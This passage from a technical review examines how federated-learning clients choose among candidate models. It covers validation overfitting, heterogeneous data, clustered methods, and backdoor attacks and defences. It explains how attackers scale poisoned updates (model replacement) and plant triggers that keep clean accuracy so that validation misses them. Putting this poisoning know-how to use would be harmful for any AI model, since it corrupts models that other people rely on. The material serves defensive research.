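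*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest parallel to local selection. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and the simplest rule was to adopt the one with the largest gain on the same 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs, 75 of about 390 changes adopted this way brought no real improvement, and the reused examples overstated the final gain by 0.43 percentage points. Accuracy still rose by 7.04 points, as much as under a strict rule that led to no false adoptions. Most of the mistakes evidently did little harm, because a change that wins by luck usually leaves the classifier about as good as it was before.

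This is reassuring for honest candidates but is little evidence about poisoned ones, since nobody in these experiments was trying to sabotage the models. The validation sets were also much larger than a client's. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), there is little cause for concern when a test set has at least 10,000 examples and nobody designs models in response to its results. Random errors are about seven times as large with 200 examples as with 10,000, and 17 times as large with 34. The exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found included competitions with only 400 and 209 public test examples, still at least as many as an MNIST client has. One advantage of local selection is that a client makes only 10 or 20 choices, while a popular competition receives thousands of submissions.

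No federated study appears to measure this overfitting directly. *Selective Knowledge Sharing for Personalized Federated Learning Under Capacity Heterogeneity* (2024) dismisses the risk for its own method because its model selection never feeds back into training, whereas local selection does. Mazetto and Zarpelão report test scores without the matching validation scores. A simple experiment would be to run their scheme twice, once with fixed validation sets and once with the 10,000 validation images redistributed among clients every round. Any test accuracy lost with the fixed sets would be due to reusing them.

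### Remedies and their cost

A separate test set corrects the final model's reported accuracy but doesn't improve the selection, and it leaves less data for choosing a model. If an MNIST client kept 100 of its 200 validation images for testing, its chance of choosing a candidate with 5 points of damage over a clean one would rise from under 1% to about 4%, under the assumptions of the earlier two-candidate comparison. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 datasets in which holding out an extra selection set made the chosen models worse.

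**Fresh or rotating examples.** Ten separate sets of 20 images would give an MNIST client fresh data in every round, but the client would then choose the damaged candidate almost one time in four. Those errors outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bias of perhaps a point. The same study found that reshuffling the training and validation data helped in tuning, where developers train each new model from scratch, so it hasn't seen its validation examples. But a federated client continues from an existing model, so reshuffling would make it score candidates on images that it trained on in earlier rounds. Clients that keep collecting labelled data can do better by validating on the newest examples before training on them.

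A client could keep its own model unless a candidate beats it by a set margin. One version of the Ladder sets this margin at one standard error of the difference between the two models, which is about 2 points for an MNIST client in the earlier comparison. The client then rejects many candidates that score higher only by luck, but late in training it also misses real gains of a point or less. The margin also makes the client's own model harder to replace if that model is slightly poisoned.

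A strict guarantee requires much larger gains. Sun and colleagues' rule limits the chance of even one false adoption during the whole search. It counts the examples on which the candidate and the current model differ, tests whether the candidate wins significantly more than half of them, and divides the permitted error among all possible histories of decisions. Suppose the total permitted error is 5%, with half reserved for this test. If an MNIST client's current model and a candidate differ on 18 images in the first round, the candidate must win 17 of them, a gain of 8 points. If the client switched models in every round, a candidate in round ten would have to win at least 58 images and lose none, a gain of 29 points. A HAR client would need a gain of 35 points in the first round.

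**Coarse or noisy scores.** Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, a reusable holdout that compares a model's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of such cases. This prevented the overfitting in their experiment with random labels. However, the constants in their proof would require about 1.4 million holdout examples to keep 150 answers within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, even if the procedure stopped after one case of overfitting. They say these constants aren't meant for practical use, but 200 examples are clearly far too few for the guarantee.

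A client could instead add a little noise to its own scores before choosing. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points would roughly double the variance of the difference between two candidates, which has about the same effect as using only half of the 200 images. Rounding the scores adds less error but creates more ties, which the client should break at random.

Moving examples from training to validation reduces every kind of luck, and it may do little harm to training. *Personalized Federated Learning with First Order Model Optimization* (2020) tested this with FedFomo, in which each client uses validation data to decide how much to take from other clients' models. Fifteen clients had an average of 3,333 CIFAR-10 images each and set aside between 1% and 90% of them. Training was faster and reached higher accuracy when they set aside less than half, and performance dropped noticeably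 above that. An MNIST client in the three-part scheme sets aside only a sixth of its 1,200 training and validation images. Raising this to 40% would give it 480 validation images and reduce the standard error of the difference between two candidates from 2.1 to 1.4 points, but would leave it with 280 fewer training images.

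## When clients hold different kinds of data

A validation score measures how well a model handles data like the client's own. If all clients have similar data, a model that works for one works for everyone, and a very bad score suggests poisoning. But real clients often have different kinds of data. Ye, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, distinguish label skew from feature skew. Under label skew, clients have different classes or different proportions of them. Under feature skew, the same class looks different from one client to the next, as the same letter does in different people's handwriting. Clients can also differ in the quality and quantity of their data. Label skew causes the most trouble for local selection, because a client can't test a model on a class it doesn't have.

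### Best for one client or best for everyone

Let L_i(w) be the expected loss of model w on client i's kind of data, and L(w) its expected loss on the data of all honest clients together. Local selection is meant to find the candidate with the lowest L_i, whereas ordinary federated training is meant to produce a model with a low L.

The right goal depends on what the client will use the model for. A phone keyboard should suit its owner, and how well it predicts a stranger's slang hardly matters. A hospital that wants help recognising a disease it has never treated needs a low L, because it relies on what the model learned from other hospitals' data. A low L also matters if the client's data may change, or if the client passes the model on to others, as in the three-part scheme.

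The one-round guarantee extends to this case with one more term. If every candidate's validation score is within e of its L_i, and its L_i is within g of its L, then the chosen candidate's L is at most 2e + 2g above the lowest L among the candidates. More validation examples reduce e but not g.

### A client with only the digits 0 to 4

Suppose a client has images of only the digits 0 to 4, while the federation as a whole has equal numbers of all ten digits. The table shows invented figures for four candidates, with the error rate as the loss.

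| Candidate | Errors on 0–4 | Errors on 5–9 | Local loss L_i | Population loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean, trained on all digits | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| B: poisoned, calls every 7 a 1 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| C: honest, from a group that rarely saw 0–4 | 60% | 2% | 60% | 31% |
| D: poisoned, damaged evenly | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The client adopts B, which gets a perfect score. With 200 validation images, A has less than a 2% chance of matching that score. With two million images, the client would choose B even more reliably, because B is the best model for the digits 0 to 4.

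If the client never has to classify a 7, B does it no harm. But the client then trains B on the digits 0 to 4, which include no examples that would correct its mistake, and uploads the updated model. Other clients in its group may have many 7s, and if the mistake remains after averaging, their training for that group is wasted.

If C and D are the only candidates, the client adopts D. C is honest and better for the federation as a whole, but its 60% error rate makes it look poisoned. Mazetto and Zarpelão expect poisoned candidates to score badly, which is reasonable when clients have similar data, but here a candidate can score badly without being poisoned or score perfectly despite being poisoned.

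An attacker can exploit this by reducing the model's accuracy only on classes that few clients have. If one honest client in ten has any 7s, the other nine can't detect the damage to B with their own validation data.

### How repeated selection sorts the clients

Over several rounds, clients with the digits 0 to 4 will tend to adopt candidates that classify those digits well, and clients with 5 to 9 will tend to adopt others. In the three-part scheme this sorting remains incomplete, because each client's upload goes to its original random group, whichever candidate the client adopted.

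Suppose that half of 50 clients have only the digits 0 to 4 and the other half only 5 to 9. About 23% of random groups of three consist of clients with the same digits, and the rest average models trained on different digits. The chance that at least one of 15 groups contains only 0–4 clients is 85%. If ten of the 50 clients are malicious and the other 40 are evenly split, the chance of getting a clean group (one with no malicious clients) made up only of 0–4 clients falls to 59%, although the chance of getting any clean group is still over 99.9%. A mixed clean group may also produce a good candidate, but a poisoned candidate that specialises in the digits 0 to 4 could beat it on those digits.

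So when clients hold very different data, the first premise has to be stronger. Each client needs a clean candidate that has also learned from data similar to its own.

### Sorting as the aim

Clustered federated learning sorts clients on purpose. It assumes that clients fall into a few clusters, such as readers of political news and readers of sports news, and trains one model per cluster without knowing in advance who belongs where. Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, proposed the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), which works as follows:

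1. The server sends k cluster models to a random selection of clients.
2. Each client computes the loss of all k models on its own data and picks the lowest.
3. The client trains that model, or computes a gradient for it, and returns the result along with its choice.
4. The server updates each cluster model using only the clients that chose it.

*Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) presents HypCluster, a nearly identical algorithm developed independently at about the same time. Step 2 is local selection. Step 4 differs from the three-part scheme because each client's work goes to the model it chose rather than to a fixed group, so clients that choose the same model train it together.

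Ghosh and colleagues proved that IFCA converges for linear regression and, more generally, for strongly convex losses, which have a single well-defined minimum. Let θ_j be the current parameters of cluster j's model, θ_j* the ideal ones and Δ the smallest distance between the ideal parameters of two clusters. For linear regression, if every model starts within Δ/4 of its ideal, one round leads with high probability to new parameters θ_j⁺ with

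‖θ_j⁺ − θ_j*‖ ≤ ½‖θ_j − θ_j*‖ + c₂(σ/p)√(d/(mn′)) + c₃ exp(−c₄(ρ/(ρ+1))²n′).

Here m is the number of clients, p the smallest cluster's share of them, d the number of parameters, n′ the number of examples a client uses per step, σ the noise in the data and ρ = Δ²/σ². The remaining c's are constants. The distance to the ideal halves each round until it reaches a floor. Part of the floor comes from limited data, and the rest comes from clients that pick the wrong cluster. The second part shrinks exponentially as clients get more examples. Local scores therefore sort clients reliably when the clusters are far apart and the models are already roughly right.

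The proof also requires a client to use fresh examples each time it chooses a model or computes a gradient, so the client must divide its data into 2T parts for T rounds. Over 20 rounds, a HAR client with about 275 training and validation records would have about seven records per part. Ghosh and colleagues use this division only in the proof.

The requirement of a good starting point is more serious. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two clients and a single parameter x. The clients' losses are (x + 0.5)² and (x − 0.5)², which are lowest at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. The two cluster models start at −1.5 and 0. Both clients pick the model at 0, where each has a loss of 0.25. Their gradients there, +1 and −1, cancel out, so that model never moves. The other model never moves either, because neither client picks it. The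 model with the lowest loss for a client now may therefore not be the one that would serve it best after training.

### Clustering on naturally divided data

*Motley* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in tests of HypCluster on datasets that divide naturally by user. When the cluster models started from random parameters, all clients were choosing the same one after a few rounds. Starting from models already trained with FedAvg helped, but training more than two clusters remained difficult. The three-part scheme is less prone to this collapse because its groups keep producing new candidates even if every client adopts the same one.

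The table gives the average accuracy per client. The second column of results is for two ordinary FedAvg models that Wu and colleagues trained independently. Each client picked the model that did better on its own data, so this method uses local selection without any sorting during training.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Better of two FedAvg models | HypCluster, two clusters | FedAvg, then local fine-tuning |
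|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwriting) | 84.4% | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| StackOverflow (next word) | 26.9% | 27.1% | 27.3% | 28.2% |
| Landmarks (photographs) | 56.4% | 56.4% | 57.3% | 77.3% |
| TedMulti (next word, two languages) | 16.0% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 16.2% |

Sorting clients into clusters helped much only on EMNIST. On StackOverflow and Landmarks, 85% and 92% of clients, respectively, ended up in the same cluster. On TedMulti the algorithm separated English from Spanish speakers, but accuracy barely rose. Ghosh and colleagues had reported gains of 5% to 8% over other methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they had created the clusters themselves, and few real populations seem to divide so neatly.

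IFCA also requires the number of clusters as an input. *Your Data, My Model* (2024) compared it with a method that doesn't, using simulated data with five clusters. IFCA did much worse when it was set to two. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) builds on IFCA, but the server groups the clients by similarity before training and creates one model per group. This gives the models a better starting point, though a malicious client could presumably try to falsify whatever the server uses to measure similarity.

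### When malicious clients choose their cluster

In IFCA a malicious client can join any cluster by naming it, so a minority of clients can take over a small cluster. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the smallest cluster has nine honest members, all ten attackers can join it and outnumber the honest members. A robust rule such as the median then fails in that cluster, even though 90% of all clients are honest.

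Tao, Yang and Kulkarni (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning*, replaced the average within each cluster by the median or the trimmed mean. They proved that the algorithm converges for strongly convex losses, again from a good start. For the trimmed mean, the proof requires roughly

4α/p ≤ β < 1/2,

where α is the malicious share of all clients, p the smallest honest cluster's share, and β the fraction of values that the server discards at each end. The malicious share must therefore be less than an eighth of p. With five equal clusters, that allows only about 2.4% of all clients to be malicious.

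The experiments used simulated linear regression with 5% malicious machines and between two and 15 clusters. The robust version generally beat plain IFCA, and every method got worse as the number of clusters grew. The proof doesn't cover these tests. The server discarded 5% of values at each end, and at that setting its condition would allow only about 0.6% malicious machines with two clusters. The attacks were also fairly mild. Malicious machines sent outlying gradients, but they picked their clusters by lowest loss, like honest machines, and did not concentrate on the smallest cluster.

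Werner and colleagues compare gradients instead of losses. Each client sends its own model to all the others, which return the gradients they compute for it on their own data. To estimate the average gradient of similar clients, the client replaces every gradient outside a certain radius of its current estimate with that estimate, averages the results and repeats. This works in the example with two clients because their gradients, +1 and −1, differ even though their losses are equal.

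Their convergence proof also covers non-convex losses, including those of suitably smooth neural networks. After T rounds, the average squared length of client i's gradient is at most on the order of

√((σ²/n_i + σ³/Δ + β_i σΔ)/T),

where n_i is the size of the client's cluster, σ² the variance of the gradients, β_i the malicious share of clients and Δ now the separation between the gradients of different clusters. The first term shrinks as more similar clients take part. The second is the cost of having to discover the clusters. The third is the damage that attackers can do by placing their gradients just inside the radius. The proof requires β_i to be small compared with the cluster's own share of the federation, so small clusters are again the most vulnerable.

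For their MNIST tests, Werner and colleagues made four clusters of 75 clients. They rotated the images by a different angle for each cluster or shifted the labels, so that a 3 counted as a 4 in one cluster and as a 5 in another.

| Method | Rotated images | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Each client trains alone | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| One model for everyone | 46.6% | 22.2% |
| IFCA | 54.6% | 65.4% |
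| Clustering by gradients | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| Training with the true clusters known | 84.7% | 85.1% |

IFCA did worse than training alone in both tests, although Ghosh and colleagues got good results with it on similar data. Sensitivity to the starting parameters may explain the difference, since Ghosh and colleagues also tried several random starts.

In another test with shifted labels, Werner and colleagues added 50 malicious clients to each of four clusters of 50 honest ones. The attackers sent very large gradients or gradients with the opposite sign. Clustering by gradients still reached high accuracy, while a single model for everyone deteriorated badly. Half the clients were malicious and each honest cluster made up only an eighth of the federation, so this result goes well beyond what the proof covers. However, both attacks are easy to tell from honest gradients, whereas the hardest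 case in the theory is an attacker who stays just inside the radius.

Werner and colleagues point out that shifted labels are also a form of label flipping. An honest client can ignore a cluster that labels every 3 as a 4 without deciding whether its members are malicious or follow a different convention. This is the best argument for choosing by local performance when clients differ. It applies only if the difference shows up in the client's own data, and candidate B's mistake doesn't show up there.

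With 300 clients, each step of the method requires almost 90,000 exchanges of models and gradients. In the MNIST tests, Werner and colleagues reduced this number by splitting the clients into 16 random subgroups at each step. They acknowledge that sharing models and gradients between clients compromises privacy. Another version needs only one upload per client at each step, but its proof assumes that clients within a cluster are statistically identical.

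### Nodes that have a single class

Elkordy and colleagues ran the most extreme test of selection under label skew, using Basil, their method that passes models around a ring of nodes. They sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by class and gave each of 100 nodes 500 images of a single class, so a model that always answers "cat" would classify every image correctly on a node that holds only cat pictures.

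Even without attackers, Basil reached only low accuracy and UBAR failed completely. Once a UBAR node's own model has learned to predict a single class, hardly any neighbour's model can match it, so each node may end up training alone. A Basil node has to adopt a model from one of its predecessors, so models keep moving between nodes and learning about other classes.

Both methods failed when 33 of the nodes attacked with random parameters or flipped signs. A model that has just come from a node with only aeroplane images may do so badly on cats that a node with only cat images can't tell it from a broken one.

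Elkordy and colleagues repaired Basil by having every node share 5% of its images before training. Each node shares 25 images and receives 2,475 from the others, almost five times as many as it started with. If it adds them to its own, its original class makes up about 24% of its data instead of 100%. This narrows the gap between local and population loss and gives the node more varied data to train on. With this sharing, Basil withstood both attacks, and under the random-parameter attack it did better than UBAR had with evenly spread data. Sharing only 0.5%, or two or three images per node, still gave reasonable results. UBAR improved much less from 5% sharing.

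The nodes share their images anonymously. Within a group, the first node sends a batch to the second, which adds its own batch, shuffles the two together and passes them on. In later rounds, each node removes its previous batch and adds a new one. Once everyone in the group has all the batches, the first node sends the collection to the other groups. With groups of 25, another node sees up to 24 possible owners for each image.

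This protection has several limits:

- The second node knows that the first batch it receives came from the first node. Elkordy and colleagues suggest making batches as small as one image, at the cost of more rounds.
- The guarantee assumes that nodes don't collude. If the neighbours on both sides of a node compare what they sent and received, they can work out what it added.
- Only the owner's identity is hidden. The images themselves become visible to everyone, so Elkordy and colleagues restrict sharing to data that aren't sensitive, such as tourist photographs of landmarks.

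Medical records would rarely qualify for sharing, and clients that can pool representative data have less need for federated learning. The sharing procedure also doesn't check labels. If the 33 malicious nodes shared mislabelled images, a third of the pool could have wrong labels, and honest nodes would use that pool both for training and for choosing a global model.

### What one client can tell about the rest

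Clients' data differ much less in the HAR experiments of Mazetto and Zarpelão, where the volunteers move differently but all performed the same six activities. The good results show that selection can cope with differences in movement, but they are little evidence of how it copes when clients lack some classes. A candidate model that labels everything "walking" gets about one record in six right for each volunteer, but it would get every record right on a client with only walking records.

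The overall F1-score could also be high even if the scheme serves some clients badly. If 27 of 30 clients with equal amounts of data got every prediction right and the other three got every one wrong, the overall score would still be 0.9. Results for each volunteer would show whether the scheme works less well for people with an unusual gait.

In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (2022), Kuo, Thaker and colleagues measured how well a few clients can choose a model for everyone. They trained models with 128 different settings, repeatedly drew 16 of them, and each time picked the one with the lowest error on a sample of clients. Using a small sample instead of all the clients raised the typical error rate by up to 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, where clients had very different classes, and by up to 2 points on three datasets that were naturally divided among clients.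 A sample of about 100 clients was enough to choose almost as well as the whole population. When Kuo and colleagues redistributed the validation data so that all clients had similar examples, choosing with small samples worked better, though still not perfectly.

On CIFAR-10 and on text from Reddit, several models made no errors on at least one client's data but did badly overall, even though nobody had poisoned them. When Kuo and colleagues favoured clients on which a model already did well, selection on CIFAR-10 could end with a model that had a 90% error rate, which is no better than guessing. These results count against local selection only if the goal is a good model for everyone. For a client that cares only about its own data, a model that makes no errors on that data is a good choice.

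### Remedies

A client can weight all the classes in its validation data equally, as the class-averaged F1 does. Suppose it has 190 validation images of the digits 0 to 4 and two of each other digit. Candidate B gets only the two 7s wrong, so its plain accuracy is 99%, but its average accuracy per class is 90%. Equal weighting also makes the score noisier, because each image of a rare digit now counts for 5 points. For a model that is 90% accurate on every digit, the standard error rises from 2.1 to 4.9 points. Two images of a digit are still much better than none, because equal weighting can't help with a class the client lacks.

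**A minimum accuracy for each class** could catch damage to a few classes that an average hides. An MNIST client with 20 images of each digit might reject any candidate that scores below 70% on any digit. An honest model with 90% accuracy on every digit would fail this test about 2% of the time. A HAR client with five records per activity would reject an equally good model 40% of the time, so small clients would need a lower minimum or more data. The rule would also reject honest specialists like candidate C.

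Pooling the judgements of many clients covers classes that a single client lacks. If half the clients have 7s, ten random clients will almost certainly include one that does. If only 5% have them, ten clients will include none 60% of the time, and 100 clients less than 1% of the time. A simple average could still hide the damage, because a candidate that loses 20 points of accuracy for 5% of clients loses only 1 point on average. Reporting a score for each class would work better, although it reveals which classes a client has. Pooling also favours the majority, so a client with unusual data should still choose for itself among the candidates that the others find acceptable. Unlike private selection, pooling also requires clients to trust what others report.

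Public data can sometimes replace the missing examples. Kuo and colleagues chose training settings on one public dataset and used them on another. This worked well when the tasks were similar, but could be worse than choosing settings at random when they weren't. They transferred settings rather than trained models, so a client that wants to test whether a model misreads 7s would still need labelled pictures of digits.

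Local fine-tuning separates the two goals by training one model for everyone and then having each client adapt a private copy to its own data. In the tests of Wu and colleagues, this beat HypCluster on three of four datasets, with a gain of about 20 points on Landmarks. It also lowered accuracy for some clients, from 5% of them on EMNIST to 40% on TedMulti. Clients with few examples lost accuracy most often, though some of the measured losses are noise from small test sets. A shortage of data had much less effect on choosing between finished models, since the client doesn't have to train on its data.

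Longer fine-tuning improved accuracy on the client's own data but reduced it on other clients' data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a client accept the tuned copy only if it beats the original by some margin. To protect the shared model, the client should also keep the tuned copy to itself and continue shared training from the untuned model. But fine-tuning won't remove the poison from candidate B, because a client with only the digits 0 to 4 has no 7s to train on.

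## Backdoors that clean validation data do not reveal

A backdoor can go undetected even on a perfectly balanced validation set, because the attacker chooses inputs that almost never occur by chance, such as handwritten digits with a small white square in one corner. It is therefore harder to detect than the candidate that classified every 7 as a 1, which only clients without 7s could miss.

A backdoor's success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's label. A client can't measure this rate, because only the attacker knows those inputs. The client's validation score doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because the attacker tries to preserve accuracy on clean data so that the attack, as *FedSurrogate* (2026) puts it, "remains undetected by basic validation".

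### A backdoored candidate with the best score

The attacker builds such a model by training on a mix of ordinary examples with correct labels and triggered examples with a label it chooses. A neural network can usually learn both tasks. The backdoor then has to survive averaging with other clients' models, which the attacker can achieve by scaling up its change to the model, a method called model replacement. Suppose three clients in a group start from model G, and the two honest ones change it only a little. If B is the backdoored model, the attacker sends G + 3(B − G), and the group's average is close to B.

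Suppose a client now compares two candidates with these invented figures:

| Candidate | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Triggered digits labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 1% |
| Backdoored | 92% | 100% |

Suppose also that on 4% of ordinary digits only the backdoored candidate is right, and on 2% only the clean one is. A client with 34 validation examples adopts the backdoored candidate 67% of the time, a client with 200 examples does so 88% of the time, and a client with 5,000 practically always does. More validation data helps against small untargeted damage, but here it makes the client more likely to choose the backdoored candidate.

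An attacker could plausibly gain those two points. Ten colluding MNIST clients have 10,000 training images between them, while an honest group of three has 3,000. The attackers also receive every candidate in every round, so they can start from the best one.

Some backdoors respond to natural features instead of an artificial trigger, so clean validation data has a slight chance of revealing them. If one image in 1,000 shows the feature, a client with 200 images has an 82% chance of having no such image. Misclassifying a single one would lower the backdoored candidate's validation accuracy by only half a percentage point.

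*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The table shows the results under A3FL, a recent attack. The last two methods are client-side defences.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 86% | 100% |
| Krum | 45% | 10% |
| FLTrust | 79% | 100% |
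| FLIP | 86% | 100% |
| FedBAP | 89% | 2% |

A client picking among these five models by clean accuracy would happen to pick FedBAP's, the safest. Without that option, the client would pick a model on which the trigger works every time and reject Krum's, on which the trigger usually fails.

Some backdoors do lower accuracy on clean data. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet et al., 2026) studied networks of 16 nodes without a server, two of them malicious. Without a defence, the honest nodes' clean accuracy was 4 to 20 points lower than when they excluded the attackers' models. The attackers had ignored everyone else's updates to keep their backdoor strong, which made their own models less accurate. Local selection would probably reject such models. An attacker can avoid the accuracy loss by including honest updates, but this weakens the backdoor, so selection makes an effective backdoor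 somewhat harder to build.

### Why honest training leaves the backdoor in place

A client that adopts a backdoored candidate then trains it on clean data, but this can be slow to remove the backdoor. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) explain why in *FL-WBC*. Let δ be the change that an attack has made to the model's parameters, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of an honest client's loss, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. One step of honest training with learning rate η turns δ into roughly (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix. If Hδ = 0, δ does not change. In their experiments, Hδ was close to zero when attacks were effective.

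Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its loss on ordinary inputs is (a − 1)², and b affects its output only on triggered inputs. If an attacker moves b from 0 to 5, honest training never moves it back, because the gradient for b is zero.

Sun and colleagues studied training, but validation has the same weakness. The validation loss is the same at b = 5 as at b = 0, so a client cannot use it to tell the two models apart. Whenever the validation data resemble the training data, the longest-lasting poison is also the least likely to show up in a validation score.

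### BaFFLe's comparison of errors by class

A real backdoor may still have side effects on clean data that an overall average hides. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) bases its defence on this possibility. It uses a single global model, and in each round ten randomly chosen clients compare the new version with recently accepted ones. If enough of them reject it, the server discards it and returns to the previous version.

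Each validating client computes two error rates per class on its own data. For class y, the source error s_y is the share of all its examples that belong to y and that the model gets wrong. The target error t_y is the share that the model wrongly labels y. If f is the last accepted model and f′ the new one, the client computes

s_y(f) − s_y(f′) and t_y(f) − t_y(f′)

for every class. With ten classes, this error-variation vector has 20 entries.

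Suppose a client has 200 images, and the new model misclassifies three more cars as birds than the old one did but corrects one mistake each on cats, deer and trucks. Its accuracy is unchanged, so local selection would rate the two models equally. In the error-variation vector, the source entry for cars and the target entry for birds are both −1.5 points. If no entry moved by more than half a point in earlier rounds, this change stands out.

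The client uses the Local Outlier Factor, a standard test for isolated points, to decide what stands out. It compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. A factor near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a larger factor means it is more isolated. The client looks back over ℓ earlier changes and uses half of them as neighbours. It votes against the new model if the latest factor exceeds the average factor of the last ℓ/4 accepted updates. With ℓ = 20, the client uses ten neighbours and averages over five updates.

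### What BaFFLe caught

Andreina and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients. Ten clients trained in each round. The clients' data differed moderately, and no validating client had any backdoor examples. A single attacker used model replacement to make the CIFAR-10 model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. On FEMNIST, the attacker made the model misread an entire class, which is closer to label flipping than to a backdoor with a rare trigger.

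In the main experiment, Andreina and colleagues started from a model that had trained for 10,000 rounds without attacks. They trained it for another 50 rounds, during which the attacker attacked the model three times, and repeated this run five times. The table gives the results when only clients validated models and five objections were enough to reject one. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

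| Look-back window ℓ | CIFAR-10, attacks missed | CIFAR-10, false alarms | FEMNIST, attacks missed | FEMNIST, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–10% | 0.7–2.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 20–60% | 0–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% |

With a window of 20, clients caught every attack and rarely raised a false alarm. When the server validated alone with the same window, it also caught every attack but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of the honest CIFAR-10 models. The clients' varied data therefore helped, even though none of it contained the backdoor.

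Each zero miss rate comes from at most 15 attacks, so the true rate could be as high as about 18%. The results also depend heavily on the window size. Andreina and colleagues suggest that a window of ten changes was too short for FEMNIST, and that a window of 30 may include so many small outliers that a new outlier no longer looks unusual. They chose 20 after seeing the results, which an operator who doesn't know what attack to expect would not have.

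The method also assumes that the accepted models in its history are clean. Andreina and colleagues tested this by attacking a new training run at rounds 100 and 300 and switching the defence on only at round 530. The early CIFAR-10 backdoors faded within a round because the model was still changing quickly, and the defence then caught all but one of the later attacks across both datasets. They did not report testing an attacker who shifts the errors slowly enough that the defence accepts each changed model into its history.

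One test used an attacker who knew the rule and its settings. The attacker adjusted each update until, on its own data, the model misclassified only backdoor examples and stayed below the rejection threshold. On CIFAR-10, client validation missed 11% of these attacks under one division of the data and none under the other two. Validation by the server alone missed a third of them under two of the three divisions. The best argument for client validation is that the attacker couldn't predict how its model would behave on data the attacker had never seen.

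It would be difficult to add this check to the three-part scheme:

- A window of 20 requires 21 accepted models, but Mazetto and Zarpelão trained for only ten rounds on MNIST and 20 on HAR.
- A candidate built from three clients probably changes more between rounds than a mature model built from ten, and larger honest changes make malicious ones harder to notice.
- A HAR client with 34 records can measure each error rate only in steps of about 3 points.
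- In the worst case, about half of BaFFLe's validating clients misjudged an adaptive attack. Ten clients voting together can make up for such mistakes, but a client choosing alone can't.

### Newer attacks and defences at the client

BaFFLe's results are from 2020, and backdoor attacks have changed since then. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) lists attacks that split a trigger across several clients, poison only selected layers, or align malicious updates with honest ones. A defence that relies on one kind of evidence can fail once the attacker optimises against it. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) similarly argues that different kinds of defence stop different kinds of backdoor and should be combined. Neither paper shows that BaFFLe's check fails against the newer attacks, but its success against one form of model replacement is weak evidence that it would stop them.

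Clients can also try to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Sun and colleagues' method adds random noise during local training to parameters in which the loss appears flat, because long-lasting poison tends to be found there. In their tests, this removed the effect of an attack within one round when clients had similar data and within five when they didn't, with almost no drop in accuracy. The attacks made the model misclassify specific examples and did not use a general trigger.

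FLIP and FedBAP train the model to ignore triggers. In FedBAP, each client searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images to any one class, since an unusually small patch is enough for the target class of a backdoored model. The server averages the patches' positions. Each client then stamps its own pattern at the averaged position on some of its images, keeps their correct labels, and trains on them.

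FLIP held the average success rate of BadNets, an older patch attack, to 4% on CIFAR-10, but A3FL still succeeded every time. FedBAP held both below 3%, but its strength, set by an adjustment step, needed tuning. Yan and colleagues found that when 40% of clients were malicious and used A3FL, the backdoor returned with the step below 3, and accuracy dropped noticeably at 4. A real operator would have to choose this setting without knowing how strong the attack is.

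Biswas and colleagues come closest to what a client in local selection could do. In their method, ARGUS, a node examines each model it receives from a neighbour:

1. For every class, it searches for a small patch that makes the model assign other images to that class. It needs at most one validation image per class.
2. If a patch works often enough, the node asks the sender's other neighbours whether they found one too.
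3. It rejects the model if enough of them found a similar patch.

Comparing patches is necessary because honest models produce false alarms. A node with mostly cat pictures sends a model that leans towards "cat", and a neighbour can easily find a patch that pushes it further. Different neighbours find different patches in an honest model but tend to find the same one in a backdoored model.

On CIFAR-10, ARGUS reduced the attack's success rate from 72% to 2% when the nodes' data differed moderately, and from 78% to 7% when it differed more strongly. Nodes that skipped the comparison and rejected every suspicious model also stopped the backdoor, but they rejected 43.5% of all updates when the nodes had similar data and over 80% when the data differed strongly. Only an eighth of the nodes were malicious, so most of the rejected models came from honest nodes. With strongly differing data, rejecting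 every suspicious model lowered accuracy by 13 points compared with rejecting only the attackers' models.

False alarms might do less harm in local selection, because a client needs only one good candidate. If a patch search wrongly rejects each clean candidate with probability 0.8, and these errors are independent, a client with ten clean candidates rejects all of them only 11% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, since they come partly from the client's own data. The client would also have to run the search for every class on every candidate in every round. No published experiment appears to combine patch search with local selection.

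ARGUS looks only for small patches and assumes that all attackers share one trigger. Biswas and colleagues leave out backdoors based on natural features, such as the striped background, the kind BaFFLe was built to find. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) describes another method, in which the server probes every update using a small labelled set without triggers. Clean data can evidently help to find a backdoor, but the defender has to do more than compute a score on them.

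### A vote that needs no detection

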